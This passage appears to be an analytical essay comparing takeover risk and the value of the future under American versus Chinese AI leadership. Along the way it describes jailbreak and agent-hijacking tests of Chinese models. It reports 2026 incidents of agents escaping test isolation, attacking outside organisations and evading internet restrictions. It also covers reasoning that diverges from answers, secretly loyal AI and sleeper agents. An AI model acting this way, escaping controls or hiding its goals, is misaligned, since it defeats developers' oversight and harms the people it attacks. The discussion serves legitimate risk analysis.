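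One weakness of this argument is that American companies mostly fear each other. A year's lead over the best Chinese company gives OpenAI little room to slow down if Anthropic is only a month behind OpenAI. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, which could be another company in California. A lead over China lets American companies be more cautious only if a government, or an agreement among the companies, stops them from racing one another.

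OscarD believes that far fewer people in China than in the United States deeply understand the risks from misaligned superintelligence, though some Chinese safety research is emerging. By one count from around 2024, Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. OscarD attributes part of the difference to the West's lead in AI research generally. This weakens the argument about m(China), because if China overtook the United States, it would presumably have a bigger and better research community than it does now, and more of its researchers would have encountered the problem in their own work.

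The United States may also be better at noticing a mistake. Several commenters point to its free press, courts and tradition of whistleblowing. One thinks the world would be less likely to hear about a near-disaster in a Chinese project, citing the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another says that if the Party decided to go all out on AI, they would not bet on a Chinese equivalent of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades.

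### What American tests of Chinese models measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025).

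Both figures come from tests that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets around a model's safeguards. The testers also ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and planted malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

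These tests measure misuse, meaning how easily a criminal could get help from a model or an outsider could hijack an agent. A model could refuse every criminal request and still have goals its makers did not intend. The results are some evidence of how much a company spends on making its model behave as intended, and a company that neglects the easy part of that job may neglect the hard part too. That is a reason to think m(China) is somewhat higher, but it does not support the idea that it is 12 times higher.

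The 2025 figures are also out of date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company released in June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at the time. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It withstood more rounds of custom-made attacks than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models.

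GLM-5.2 did worse on other tests. It refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American models. Z.ai published no test results of its own on safeguards, on hijacking or on the model's hacking abilities.

CAISI used different tests in 2025 and 2026, so the results can't show exactly how much Chinese safeguards improved. The comparison with American models is also uneven, because CAISI tested those models with the extra filters their companies run, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters Z.ai might use for customers. This is a fair test of what a criminal could get from a downloadable model, since anyone can remove its refusals by modifying the weights, but a less fair test of how careful Z.ai is.

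Beijing requires Chinese models to follow the official line on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and some people suspect that training a model to give evasive answers might make it better at deception generally. A LessWrong essay from June 2026, on whether a Chinese win would be much worse, looked for evidence of this and found none. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%, while two OpenAI models scored 47% and 59%. In a game with hidden roles, the American models Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o deceived better than any of the Chinese models.

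The first test included no American models other than OpenAI's, and the second used old models. A finding raised in the comments is more worrying. When researchers audited DeepSeek's model, politically sensitive material often appeared in its internal reasoning but disappeared or changed in its final answer. The essay's writer considers this censorship, much like an American model refusing to explain how to make methamphetamine. But safety researchers hope to catch misaligned models by reading their reasoning, and want it to match the answer. Training that separates the two on one subject could weaken that method, even if the model has no bad intentions.

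### Whether the Party would stop a dangerous AI

The opposite case starts from the CCP's fear of losing power. Victor Shih, director of the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, made it in a May 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. Ding, who would be responsible for any large Chinese AI project, said that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih thinks the Party considers the brakes as important as the AI.

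The June 2026 essay's writer changed their mind about the race after hearing this. The essay argues that if the main danger is an AI that nobody controls, then the more obsessed with power one thinks the Party is, the more one can trust it to prevent that disaster, because a government determined to have no rivals would not tolerate a machine as one. Chinese officials are also already involved in the industry. In the scenario AI 2027, by contrast, the American government acts only after a whistleblower leaks a memo.

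Shih's words support a narrower claim. He told Patel that the Party is "very afraid that some actor" inside or outside it will use AI to seize power. That fear of people leads to controls on who can use a powerful system and to a way of shutting everything down. The off switch would also help against a misaligned AI, if someone knew when to use it. Controls on users would help much less, because a misaligned system might behave well for its authorised users until it could act without being stopped.

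The essay also relies on the fact that Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, which reduces companies' incentive to buy AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Even with the highest estimate of Chinese government funding the essay cites, $56 billion, China's total would be less than a quarter of American private investment.

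These facts show that China has priorities other than winning the race, but not that it is concerned about misalignment. Its desire for a domestic chip industry explains the first fact, and its fear of unemployment and unrest explains the second. A government that slows AI down to protect jobs might speed it up again once it needed AI to make up for a shrinking workforce. Still, a slowdown for reasons unrelated to misalignment also gives safety researchers more time.

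The standard reply is that officials in authoritarian states hide bad news. The essay also makes this point, with Chernobyl as the example. An engineer in such a state who noticed a model deceiving its testers would have to report it through a system that punishes troublemakers, and could not safely go to the press. Everyone handling the report would know that the leadership wanted to beat the Americans.

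Shih's description of how China makes decisions reinforces this. Members of the Standing Committee once had roughly equal rank and sometimes overruled the Party's leader. Xi Jinping has moved many decisions from the committee to smaller groups that he heads. Most of the other members of these groups are his juniors, and nobody debates policy with him. Officials who stall risk being purged. Shih says experts have many channels for advising the leadership, but the Party's instinct to preserve its power repeatedly leads to bad policy, even when a better policy would not threaten its survival.

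So whether China would stop dangerous AI development depends heavily on Xi's beliefs. If he became convinced that superintelligence might escape control, he could probably halt Chinese development faster than any American president could halt American development. If he didn't, it is hard to see who would overrule him. Shih told Patel that Xi cares about technology mainly because of competition with the United States, and that "he wants to win". That motive is a poor starting point for deciding whether to stop. Estimates of m(China) should therefore be more uncertain than estimates of m(US), which is how niplav treated them.

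According to a report quoted in *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, nations that believe they are slightly behind in a technology race have historically been willing to take the greatest risks to catch up. China is in that position now. If it took the lead, the United States would be behind, and American companies and the government would be under enormous pressure to drop precautions. Because the country in second place can also build a misaligned AI, m(China) has to include the risk from what Americans would do if they were losing.

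### What happened in August and September 2026

The June essay's claim that American laboratories had never slowed down was reasonable when it came out, but it was out of date within three months. In 2023 the laboratories had ignored an open letter, signed by many prominent people, that asked for a six-month halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations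 during misconfigured tests, halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

A second round came in September, when an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

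These events support the American case in one respect. Companies in a fierce commercial race stopped valuable work, told the public why, and allowed outsiders to investigate. If the arguments about openness are right, the world would be less likely to find out about a similar incident at a Chinese company, so a lack of news from China would be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong there.

They also show American systems escaping their developers' controls, which is a mild version of what m measures. And the companies paused after agents had visibly misbehaved. Researchers worry most about a takeover by an AI that gives no visible warning, and neither company has shown that it would stop without one. Several of the pauses lasted only a few weeks, much less than the American lead on most estimates, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop if stopping meant falling behind.

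Washington's response is closer to what the June essay predicted. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety, according to the Associated Press. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. The same day Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. This is some evidence for the doubt, raised in the opening post of the October 2025 discussion, that the American government can be relied on to press a stop button.

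On September 25 the United States announced a regular dialogue with Beijing and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. Another exchange is due by November. If this works, it would lower the risk under either leader. It could also bring m(US) and m(China) closer together, because each side would learn from the other's accidents. But the two governments have not agreed to limit anything, and it is too early to change either number much.

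### If takeover is likely whoever leads

All of this assumes that a careful developer has a decent chance of success. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject that assumption. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers using current methods can't give a superintelligence the goals they choose, and that the developer's nationality therefore makes no difference to the result.

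In a 2024 essay, the physicist Max Tegmark argued against the plan, associated with Dario Amodei, for a coalition of democracies to win the AI race and use its superiority to secure a good future. He called this idea the "entente delusion". His reason was that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He called the competition a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either one finishes.

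*The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, says that AI systems as general as humans would probably lead quickly to systems far beyond them. It gives the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. If AI research went the same way, a country with a lead of a few months would have very little time to notice a problem and fix it, however much it wanted to.

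High takeover risk makes D small. The earlier values for the future if humans stay in control were 0.6 under an American lead and 0.4 under a Chinese one. With takeover risks of 10% under an American lead and 20% under a Chinese one, D is 0.22. With risks of 95% and 97%, it is 0.018, about a twelfth as much. In the second case, reducing the American risk from 95% to 92% would be worth as much as the difference between an American and a Chinese lead. Someone who holds this view could despise the CCP and still think nearly all effort should go into preventing anyone from building the technology.

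This conclusion holds only if the risk is close to 1, and people who take the danger seriously often put it well below that. With risks of 50% and 70%, D is still 0.18. *alesziegler's quick takes* goes too far in claiming that export controls on China make sense only for someone very confident that an American superintelligence would turn out well. Someone who gives the United States even odds of a good outcome and China worse odds also has a reason to prefer an American lead. The argument is stronger when it says that hostile measures destroy the trust a joint pause would require. That loss of trust could outweigh the benefit of a longer lead.

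Evidence for a risk as high as 95% is indirect, since nobody has built a superintelligence. The incidents of 2026 show that developers can't yet reliably contain much weaker systems, though they also show developers detecting the failures and responding. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the response to fail against a system smarter than the people responding, while Greenblatt's 7% reflects a belief that enough effort could succeed. This disagreement affects D more than anything known about Chinese safety research does.

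Even someone who thinks losing control of AI is almost certain may care who is ahead, because it could affect the chance of stopping AI development. One commenter in the October 2025 discussion argues that a leader can pause until its rivals catch up, so a longer lead allows a longer pause. American safety campaigners probably have more influence over American companies and officials than over Chinese ones. The commenter also expects Beijing to be more receptive to a ban proposed by a country that is ahead, because the same proposal from a country that was behind would look like a trick to slow down a competitor.

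Tegmark expects less to depend on the lead. He thinks each government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building AI they can't control, whatever the other does, and that the two could then press other countries to do the same. Shih's account gives some reason to think Beijing could agree. But the Party wants to control the means of stopping AI itself, and before stopping it would have to believe that the Americans had stopped too.

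## What a future controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would be worth

In the formula, w(China) is the value of a future in which AI stays under human control and the leaders of the CCP control it. People rarely put a number on this value. A LessWrong commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* attributed two fifths of the harm of China winning to takeover risk and three fifths to a worse far future, but didn't estimate the total harm.

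niplav's simulation comes closer. It gives 0.80 to futures in which China wins a race without a catastrophe, on a scale where a consortium's future is worth 1. That average includes futures where China leads and never rules anyone else. If half of them ended in Chinese control and the rest were worth 1, Chinese control itself would be worth 0.6.

OscarD expects a CCP-run future to miss most of the value it could have had. He gives no number, but on MacAskill and Trammell's scale his view means less than 0.5, and possibly far less. He also publishes as Oscar Delaney, works in international AI governance and says he has no particular expertise on China. He isn't American but has plenty of American friends, and he wrote his essay of 22 October 2025 partly to check whether his support for the United States in the AI race was just selfish.

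He judges a future almost entirely by how well the beings in it live, so liberty and democracy count only if they make lives go better. He warns that anyone who values them for their own sake should expect a CCP-controlled future to be considerably worse than he estimates.

### Why present-day repression counts for little in this view

The usual case against the CCP starts with its treatment of Tibetans and Uyghurs. OscarD calls this deeply tragic but thinks it will have little effect on the total value of the future. If the CCP controlled the far future, most people in it, whether biological or digital, would probably be culturally Han Chinese. The government might have brutally assimilated the minorities by then, or included few of them when it settled space. If 10 million people suffer persecution and 10 trillion people live later, there will be one victim for every million people who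 live later.

The sum is correct, but it leaves out what the persecution suggests about how the Chinese government would use its power. If it controlled the far future, it would have power over many beings who couldn't resist it, perhaps including digital minds, and its treatment of Uyghurs is some of the best available evidence of how it would treat them. The persecution can therefore lower a reasonable estimate of w(China) even though it is too small to matter in the total. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues similarly that the repression of Hong Kong, Tibet and especially Xinjiang bodes badly for anyone thinking of entrusting civilisation to Xi Jinping.

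On censorship, OscarD argues that rulers need harsh repression only while they fear losing power. If everyone knew that a superintelligence made rebellion impossible, the Party might tolerate protests and rude speeches. Tiny drones could incapacitate anyone who attempted serious violence, so the police would have less reason to control what people think. He tentatively expects people would have somewhat more personal freedom than they do in China today.

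He also gives reasons to doubt this. Authoritarian governments have rarely loosened control even when they were secure, and free speech that can't change anything may not add much to a life. Two more doubts come from how such a system would work. AI would make surveillance cheaper as well as less necessary, so a government with little to fear might keep it anyway. And in Victor Shih's account, from the previous section, Party leaders fear rivals inside the Party as well as outside it. Even if a superintelligence could crush street protests, leaders would still face the danger that a colleague might take control of it.

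Planned economies have innovated more slowly than liberal democracies, partly because no ministry could process all the information that markets handle. OscarD worries less about central planning in the future because a superintelligence might be able to process it. He expects a superintelligence would at least avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to a catastrophic famine around 1960. He later conceded that a future economy could be so complicated that markets would still work better.

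From all this he concludes that average welfare under CCP rule would probably be fairly high. Replies to his essay include some evidence about welfare in China now. In the World Happiness Report, people in China rate their lives at 5.921 on average, 68th of 147 countries, just below South Korea at 6.038 and well below Taiwan at 6.669. A commenter also pointed out that China came first in a 2023 Ipsos survey, but withdrew much of the point after learning that Ipsos had questioned people only online, which misses many of the rural poor.

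These scores make it hard to believe that life under the CCP is miserable for most people, but they are much weaker evidence about life under a CCP that no longer needs its people to work, fight or pay taxes.

### Why most of the value could still be lost

OscarD thinks the best possible futures are very different from today, and that reaching them would take what he calls moral innovation. In recent centuries, people have begun to take seriously the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations. His impression is that most of these changes began in the West and reached China later, if at all. A society where moral innovation stopped could be comfortable for a billion years without learning how much better its future could be.

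He expects power under the CCP to stay with one leader or a few. He thinks any undiscovered moral truths are probably strange, and that a liberal society with many competing views is more likely to find them than one with an official doctrine. He thinks the argument works even if there are no moral truths, because wider debate would still lead to results more people could accept.

Much of his evidence is weak, as he partly admits. When a commenter asked him for a source for his claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, he said it was "more vibes-based". He hears far more often about important Chinese science than about important Chinese philosophy, though he knows that what he hears has a Western slant. He also measures moral progress by the spread of views he holds himself, such as utilitarianism and sentientism, the view that every being that can feel matters morally. A Confucian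 who measured progress by how well families and officials meet their obligations would get a different ranking.

His comparison also leaves out part of Chinese ethics. One commenter mentions Mohism, a Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences and stressed human equality long before utilitarianism existed. OscarD offers his own counterexample, that the Soviet Union had more women in paid work than the West from early on.

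OscarD cites a statistic on charity in which China came last among 24 large countries, giving 0.03% of its national income, while the United States gave 1.44%. He puts little weight on it, and it is hard to interpret. A commenter who had asked Chinese acquaintances to donate to a malaria charity reported that they usually considered such help a job for the local government.

OscarD's comparison with Taiwan is more persuasive. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but has become a democracy, and he thinks it does much better than the mainland on pluralism and on moral and institutional innovation. He therefore attributes this difference to the CCP's system of government rather than to Chinese values.

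Survey research supports him on this point. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* summarises a 2011 study by Christian Welzel. It used data from 87 countries to test whether Asian cultures resist values such as personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression. Japan scored higher on these values than the United States and Britain, and the gap between East and West disappeared once Welzel accounted for education, access to information and scientific output. So Chinese people might want a more open society as they become more educated, but public opinion would improve w(China) only if the rulers had to pay attention to it.

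**Whether the rulers would want to become wiser.** A superintelligence might be an excellent moral philosopher. The number of human philosophers in Beijing would then matter much less, and the outcome would depend on whether the rulers asked the superintelligence hard questions and acted on the answers. Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point in a comment on OscarD's essay, arguing that if power is concentrated, the important thing is the leaders' attitude to becoming wiser and how they prefer to work out what to do. OscarD replied that wise advice might be enough, though he allowed that the rulers might need to be wise themselves.

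Shih says nobody debates policy with Xi, and a leader who discourages disagreement from colleagues may not welcome it from an AI. The Party could also train the AI not to disagree. But Xi will not rule forever unless technology extends his life, and nobody knows what his successors would ask an AI.

Suppose that Chinese rulers either reflect seriously on what is good and act on it, or preserve a pleasant society that never changes much. How much the difference matters depends on the scale used to value futures. The table gives w(China) for two readers, using invented values. The ambitious reader agrees with MacAskill that a pleasant, unchanging society is worth very little compared with the best feasible future, and gives it 0.05 and the reflective future 0.6. The easily satisfied reader gives the pleasant society 0.8 and the reflective future 0.9.

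| | 10% chance that the rulers reflect | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious reader | 0.105 | 0.215 |
| Easily satisfied reader | 0.81 | 0.83 |

For the ambitious reader, the chance of reflection determines most of the value, and a modest change in that chance doubles w(China). It hardly matters to the other reader, even though both could accept everything OscarD says about welfare under the CCP.

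Wei Dai makes a different objection to the argument about pluralism. He expects the most efficient economy after AGI to consist of many copies of one AI, or of AIs that share its values, because they waste nothing on conflicting interests. If he is right, the variety of competing views that OscarD hopes for could disappear whichever country leads, and its loss would no longer be a reason to score the CCP lower than others. When OscarD doubted that anyone could know in advance with much confidence which economic system would be most efficient, Dai granted that there would probably be many surprises, and said he was mostly claiming that economics and government after AGI won't look much like today's.

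**Animals and digital minds.** If the future contains vast numbers of animals or digital minds, how much its rulers care about them could matter more than everything else. OscarD thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, though he notes that American factory farming is awful and that concern for animals may come with wealth. One of his readers suggested that a government focused on efficiency might replace meat sooner than the United States, where meat substitutes are more likely to become a political fight.

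Participants in the April 2025 thread, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, also disagreed about this. Some cited China's lack of specific animal welfare laws, while others cited Buddhism, which recognised that animals can feel long before the idea became popular in the West. They gave both 5% and 14% as the share of Chinese people who are vegetarian. None of this is good evidence about how the Party would treat digital minds, which have no lobby or legal protection in China or the United States.

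### If liberty matters in itself

Many people would reject OscarD's premise because they think a person ruled without consent has lost something even if they feel fine, and that a people has a right to choose its government whether or not it chooses well. On this view, happiness scores don't measure everything that is bad about a comfortable dictatorship, and no superintelligence could make up for the rest by providing more comfort.

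A simple way to include liberty is to rate it separately from welfare and take a weighted average. Suppose a future under the CCP rates 0.8 for welfare and 0.1 for liberty. A reader who cares only about welfare puts w(China) at 0.8. With the same beliefs about China, a reader who gives liberty a quarter of the weight gets 0.625, and one who gives it half gets 0.45.

This also changes the significance of OscarD's predictions. If the Party relaxed its control because nobody could overthrow it, people could speak more freely but would have less political power than ever. Someone who values liberty as the absence of interference would consider that an improvement, while someone who values self-government would conclude that it had been permanently lost.

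Minority cultures raise a similar problem. A sum of welfare stays the same when a culture disappears, as long as equally happy people take its place. Anyone who thinks the survival of Tibetan culture has value of its own would count its assimilation as a loss, however many happy Han Chinese later live in space. OscarD says he has set this kind of value aside, so leaving it out isn't a mistake in his reasoning. But his conclusion that welfare would be fairly high doesn't settle w(China) for readers who do value cultures for their own sake.

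Valuing liberty doesn't necessarily imply a large loss on the billion-year scale. Someone might believe that freedom matters a great deal for people alive now but be unsure whether it would matter in the same way to digital minds in another galaxy. That person would lower w(China) by an amount between the two extremes.

### Whether the Party would share the wealth

Some people rate a CCP-controlled future higher because they care most about equality. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expects an American AGI to enrich billionaires and leave everyone else powerless, with a basic income at best. The commenter expects China to share the wealth more equally, and considers equal distribution "at least 100x more important" than American free speech.

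Taken literally, that ratio makes almost the whole value of the future depend on whether the Party would share. If each good has a score from 0 to 1 and distribution gets a hundred times the weight of free speech, losing all free speech would reduce the total by as much as a fall of 0.01 in the distribution score. The commenter admitted to knowing little about Xi and to assuming that his government is less corrupt and more caring than the American one.

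A long reply described Xi as "a mixed bag" who seems to believe in parts of the socialist ideal. He has run campaigns against inequality and corruption, and he boasts, with some exaggeration, of having ended extreme poverty. But he strongly opposes what he calls welfarism, generous public benefits that he thinks make people lazy. In economic slumps his government has preferred subsidising strategic industries to helping households buy more. It has restricted video games and boy bands, and tells young people to "eat bitterness", meaning to put up with hardship because it builds character.

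According to the reply, AGI might change this attitude, since the leadership may dislike welfare partly because it fears the effect on the budget, and AGI could make almost anything affordable. That would help if cost is the main objection, but a leader who thinks comfort is bad for people could keep withholding it after it became free.

OscarD points out that governments look after their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI does the work, people may have to rely on political power, and Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. He thinks the CCP would probably still care enough about its people to share the gains, but he isn't sure. If he is right about the danger, it is difficult to trade liberty against equality, because people who lose their liberty are less able to defend equality. That gives even the commenter who would accept a hundred-to-one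 trade some reason to care about elections.

One of OscarD's readers considers shared abundance the strongest argument for a CCP-led AGI, and says a party that is still officially communist is more likely to try to share the benefits. But the reader also says the Party might keep the benefits for itself, concentrating wealth in the state as critics fear it will be concentrated in American companies.

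### The chance of a future worse than extinction

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an enormous scale, which could push a future's score below zero. The commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* who listed the main reasons for fearing a Chinese win suspects that some people who talk only about extinction also fear being enslaved by the CCP, and that this possibility feels awful enough to influence them even if they think it is unlikely.

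A small chance of a very bad future may rightly have a large effect on an estimate. If w(China) would ordinarily be 0.2, but there is a 2% chance of a future that scores −5 (five times as bad as the best feasible future is good), the average falls by half, to about 0.1. An estimate that covers only the typical case may therefore be badly wrong.

Wei Dai slightly prefers the CCP, largely because of this kind of worry. He feels "pretty torn", and his family's history with the CCP would give him reason to prefer the other side. He pointed out to OscarD that the West has more utilitarians but also many more people who believe that some behavior, and even some thoughts, deserve eternal punishment. He also fears that Western subcultures could break away with enormous computing power and govern their own space colonies however they liked. OscarD replied that he hadn't been thinking about belief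 in hell.

In February 2026 David Althaus replied to Dai with results from a survey he and Clare Harris had conducted in several countries. It asked people whether they agreed with various statements, including that they would, if they could, create a system that inflicts endless unbearable pain on those who deserve it. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed statements like this, compared with about 10–14% of Americans, even though most people in China are atheists or agnostics. Althaus said that if the results hold up, worries about eternal punishment count against a Chinese future.

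Dai then found a table suggesting that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of all people deserved eternal unbearable pain. He found this so implausible that he suspected an error or careless answers. Althaus explained that the table covered almost all 2,980 participants. The published results used only the 1,084 who remained after the researchers removed people who failed two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave invalid birth years or gave amounts that didn't add up. Among those 1,084, a quarter of the Chinese respondents still thought at least 10% of people deserved such pain.

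Dai was only partly satisfied, arguing that if Chinese participants had been careless more often, the ones who passed the filter might still be less reliable than the Americans. Harris answered that people choosing at random would rarely count as endorsing eternal punishment. To be counted in the main result, a respondent had to agree that hell should exist or that people should create it, choose "Forever", the last of 11 durations, and say that at least 1% of people deserved it. She added that the share endorsing eternal punishment hardly changed when the researchers removed all the filters.

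Her answer deals well with random clicking. Someone choosing at random picks "Forever" about one time in eleven, and if they agree with the hell question half the time, they pass both tests less than 5% of the time. Even if a fifth of the Chinese respondents had answered at random, they would have added less than one percentage point to the share who passed both. Her tests are weaker against people who agree with everything and always pick the last option, because they would count as wanting an eternal hell. The habit of agreeing also varies between countries.

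The sample is also too small to compare the two countries reliably. The 1,084 respondents came from several countries, and even if 250 had come from China and 250 from the United States, the margin of error on the difference between them would have been about six percentage points, roughly the size of the difference itself. The survey is therefore good evidence that a worrying minority in both countries will endorse eternal punishment in a questionnaire, but not that this minority is larger in China.

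The survey also measures the public's views, but w(China) depends on a few rulers. Agreeing with a statement in an online survey is much easier than creating a hell, and a leader's cruelty would probably have more to do with enemies than with theology. Dai's argument has the same weakness, since we can't infer from the number of Americans who believe in hell what an American president with a superintelligence would do.

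Opinions also differ on whether American or Chinese leadership in AI would lead to a wider range of outcomes. One reader of OscarD's essay expects an American future to vary more, which would make the worst cases more likely there. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expects the opposite, that Chinese leadership would raise the chances of both enormous suffering and a benevolent world ruler. Neither gives evidence, but there is a plausible argument for the second view, since outcomes depend more on a leader's character when one person makes the decisions.

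The most extreme fear in the April 2025 thread is that a CCP superintelligence would favor the Han so strongly that it would kill everyone else. The person who raised it argued partly that China has only one other significant ethnic group, but another participant pointed out that several minorities are about as large as the Uyghurs. OscarD expects forced assimilation, based on the same record of repression. The repression in Xinjiang is severe, but it doesn't make it likely that the CCP would plan to kill the other 80% or so of humanity.

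### Whether the Party would stay the same

The commenter titotal objects that OscarD treats the CCP's present values as permanent, although its leaders' outlook has changed massively several times in the last century. Powerful AI would transform the economy, and past economic changes have transformed countries' ideas and governments. Chinese people who no longer had to work might spend more time on moral philosophy.

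OscarD agrees that this is possible, but expects rulers with a superintelligence to be able to lock in their values unless they deliberately choose openness. China's largest recent change of direction, from Mao's economics to a much more capitalist system, came under new leaders after Mao died. A ruler who could program a successor, or live indefinitely, could prevent such a change. The estimate then depends on when lock-in happens and who is in charge at the time. Today's CCP is a reasonable guide if lock-in happens within a few years. If it takes several decades, today's CCP may be about as good a guide as Mao's would have been to the China of 2010.

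A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* objected to dismissing China as an arbitrary tyranny and pointed to popular pressure as another source of change. Under the old idea of the mandate of heaven, a ruler who oppressed the people lost the right to rule, and revolt became legitimate. The participant argued that today the masses can push the Party back on course if a leader becomes an unpopular dictator, and concluded that a Chinese superintelligence could become friendly to humans from a different starting point.

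This has some truth as a description of the past, but a superintelligence that makes revolt impossible also removes the Party's reason to listen to the people. OscarD hopes that secure rulers would relax, while the participant hopes that nervous rulers would respond to the people. These hopes depend on opposite conditions, so readers who give w(China) a high value can't rely on both.

Another participant thinks all such comparisons may be irrelevant, because neither the *Communist Manifesto* nor the *Federalist Papers* explains what to do with godlike power, and a culture's humaneness and the psychology of particular people may matter more than political systems. OscarD mentions Scott Alexander's argument that we shouldn't care much whether a company, the American government or the CCP controls superintelligence. OscarD disagrees because he thinks the three differ in how likely they are to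 reflect on what is good. He told a reader he was fairly confident that a US-led future would be better by his values, but "quite uncertain how large this effect is".

### People outside China

Tomás B., who started the April 2025 discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, wanted to know how someone who is neither American nor Chinese would fare. One participant thinks it depends on whether the rulers consider their values right for everyone or only for themselves. A Chinese AI might hold that Confucian thought suits China and that foreigners can keep their own inferior philosophies as long as they do China no harm. Foreigners would then keep their way of life, but they might not get much of the new wealth, because the rulers could prefer to keep them too weak to be a threat.

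Others in the discussion expect the Party to care less about foreigners than an American government would. One argues that Confucian thought gives less weight to strangers than the Western tradition of universal human rights does. Another reports that people they met in China were usually confused by the idea that a country might not put itself first. These are impressions from a few conversations and a broad reading of a long tradition, and China also produced Mohism, which taught equal concern for everyone.

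Even indifferent rulers might create a good future if they were wealthy enough. A commenter under OscarD's essay points to the dictator game, an experiment in which one person receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger. People frequently give something. The commenter suspects that almost anyone would give away a small fraction of an extreme abundance, and that this would make the world a very good place compared with today, but admits that nobody has run the experiment with enormous sums. It also hasn't been run with people who spent decades eliminating rivals to get the money, and they might give less.

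## What a future led by the United States would be worth

OscarD's main worry about a future led by China is that one leader or a small group would decide everything. That could also happen in one led by the United States. Power in the country may stay divided among elected officials, courts, companies and voters, but a president, another senior official or the head of an AI company might use AI to seize control.

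So w(US), the value of a future that the United States controls, has to be an average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An American lead has the value of a democratic future only if power stays divided, and many estimates include only that outcome.

Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that an American-controlled future scores 0.8 if power stays divided and 0.3 if someone seizes it, and that the chance of a seizure is 20%. Then:

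w(US) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

With these scores, every ten-point rise in the chance of a seizure lowers w(US) by 0.05.

If a future under the CCP scores 0.3, the same as one under an American dictator, the advantage of American control is the 0.5 that divided power adds, multiplied by the 80% chance that power stays divided, or 0.4. For someone who thinks dictators are much the same everywhere, the only reason to prefer American control is that American democracy might survive.

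### How a small group could seize power

Coups are very rare in established democracies, partly because plotters need many people to cooperate. Soldiers must follow their orders, officials must keep the government running, and everyone else must keep working. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers.

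One of their mechanisms is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one person. A president could insist that military robots follow the commander in chief. During a crisis with a rival country, the armed forces might deploy the robots before anyone had settled how they should respond to an illegal order from the president. Davidson said on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that current law might allow such a robot army, though he thought it would go against the clear intention of the Constitution. A president could also replace civil servants with loyal AI.

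Secret loyalties, in which AI systems would appear to serve the law and the public while advancing one person's interests, are harder to arrange. If a company had replaced most of its researchers with AI, its chief executive could tell the AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment. As a proof of concept, researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

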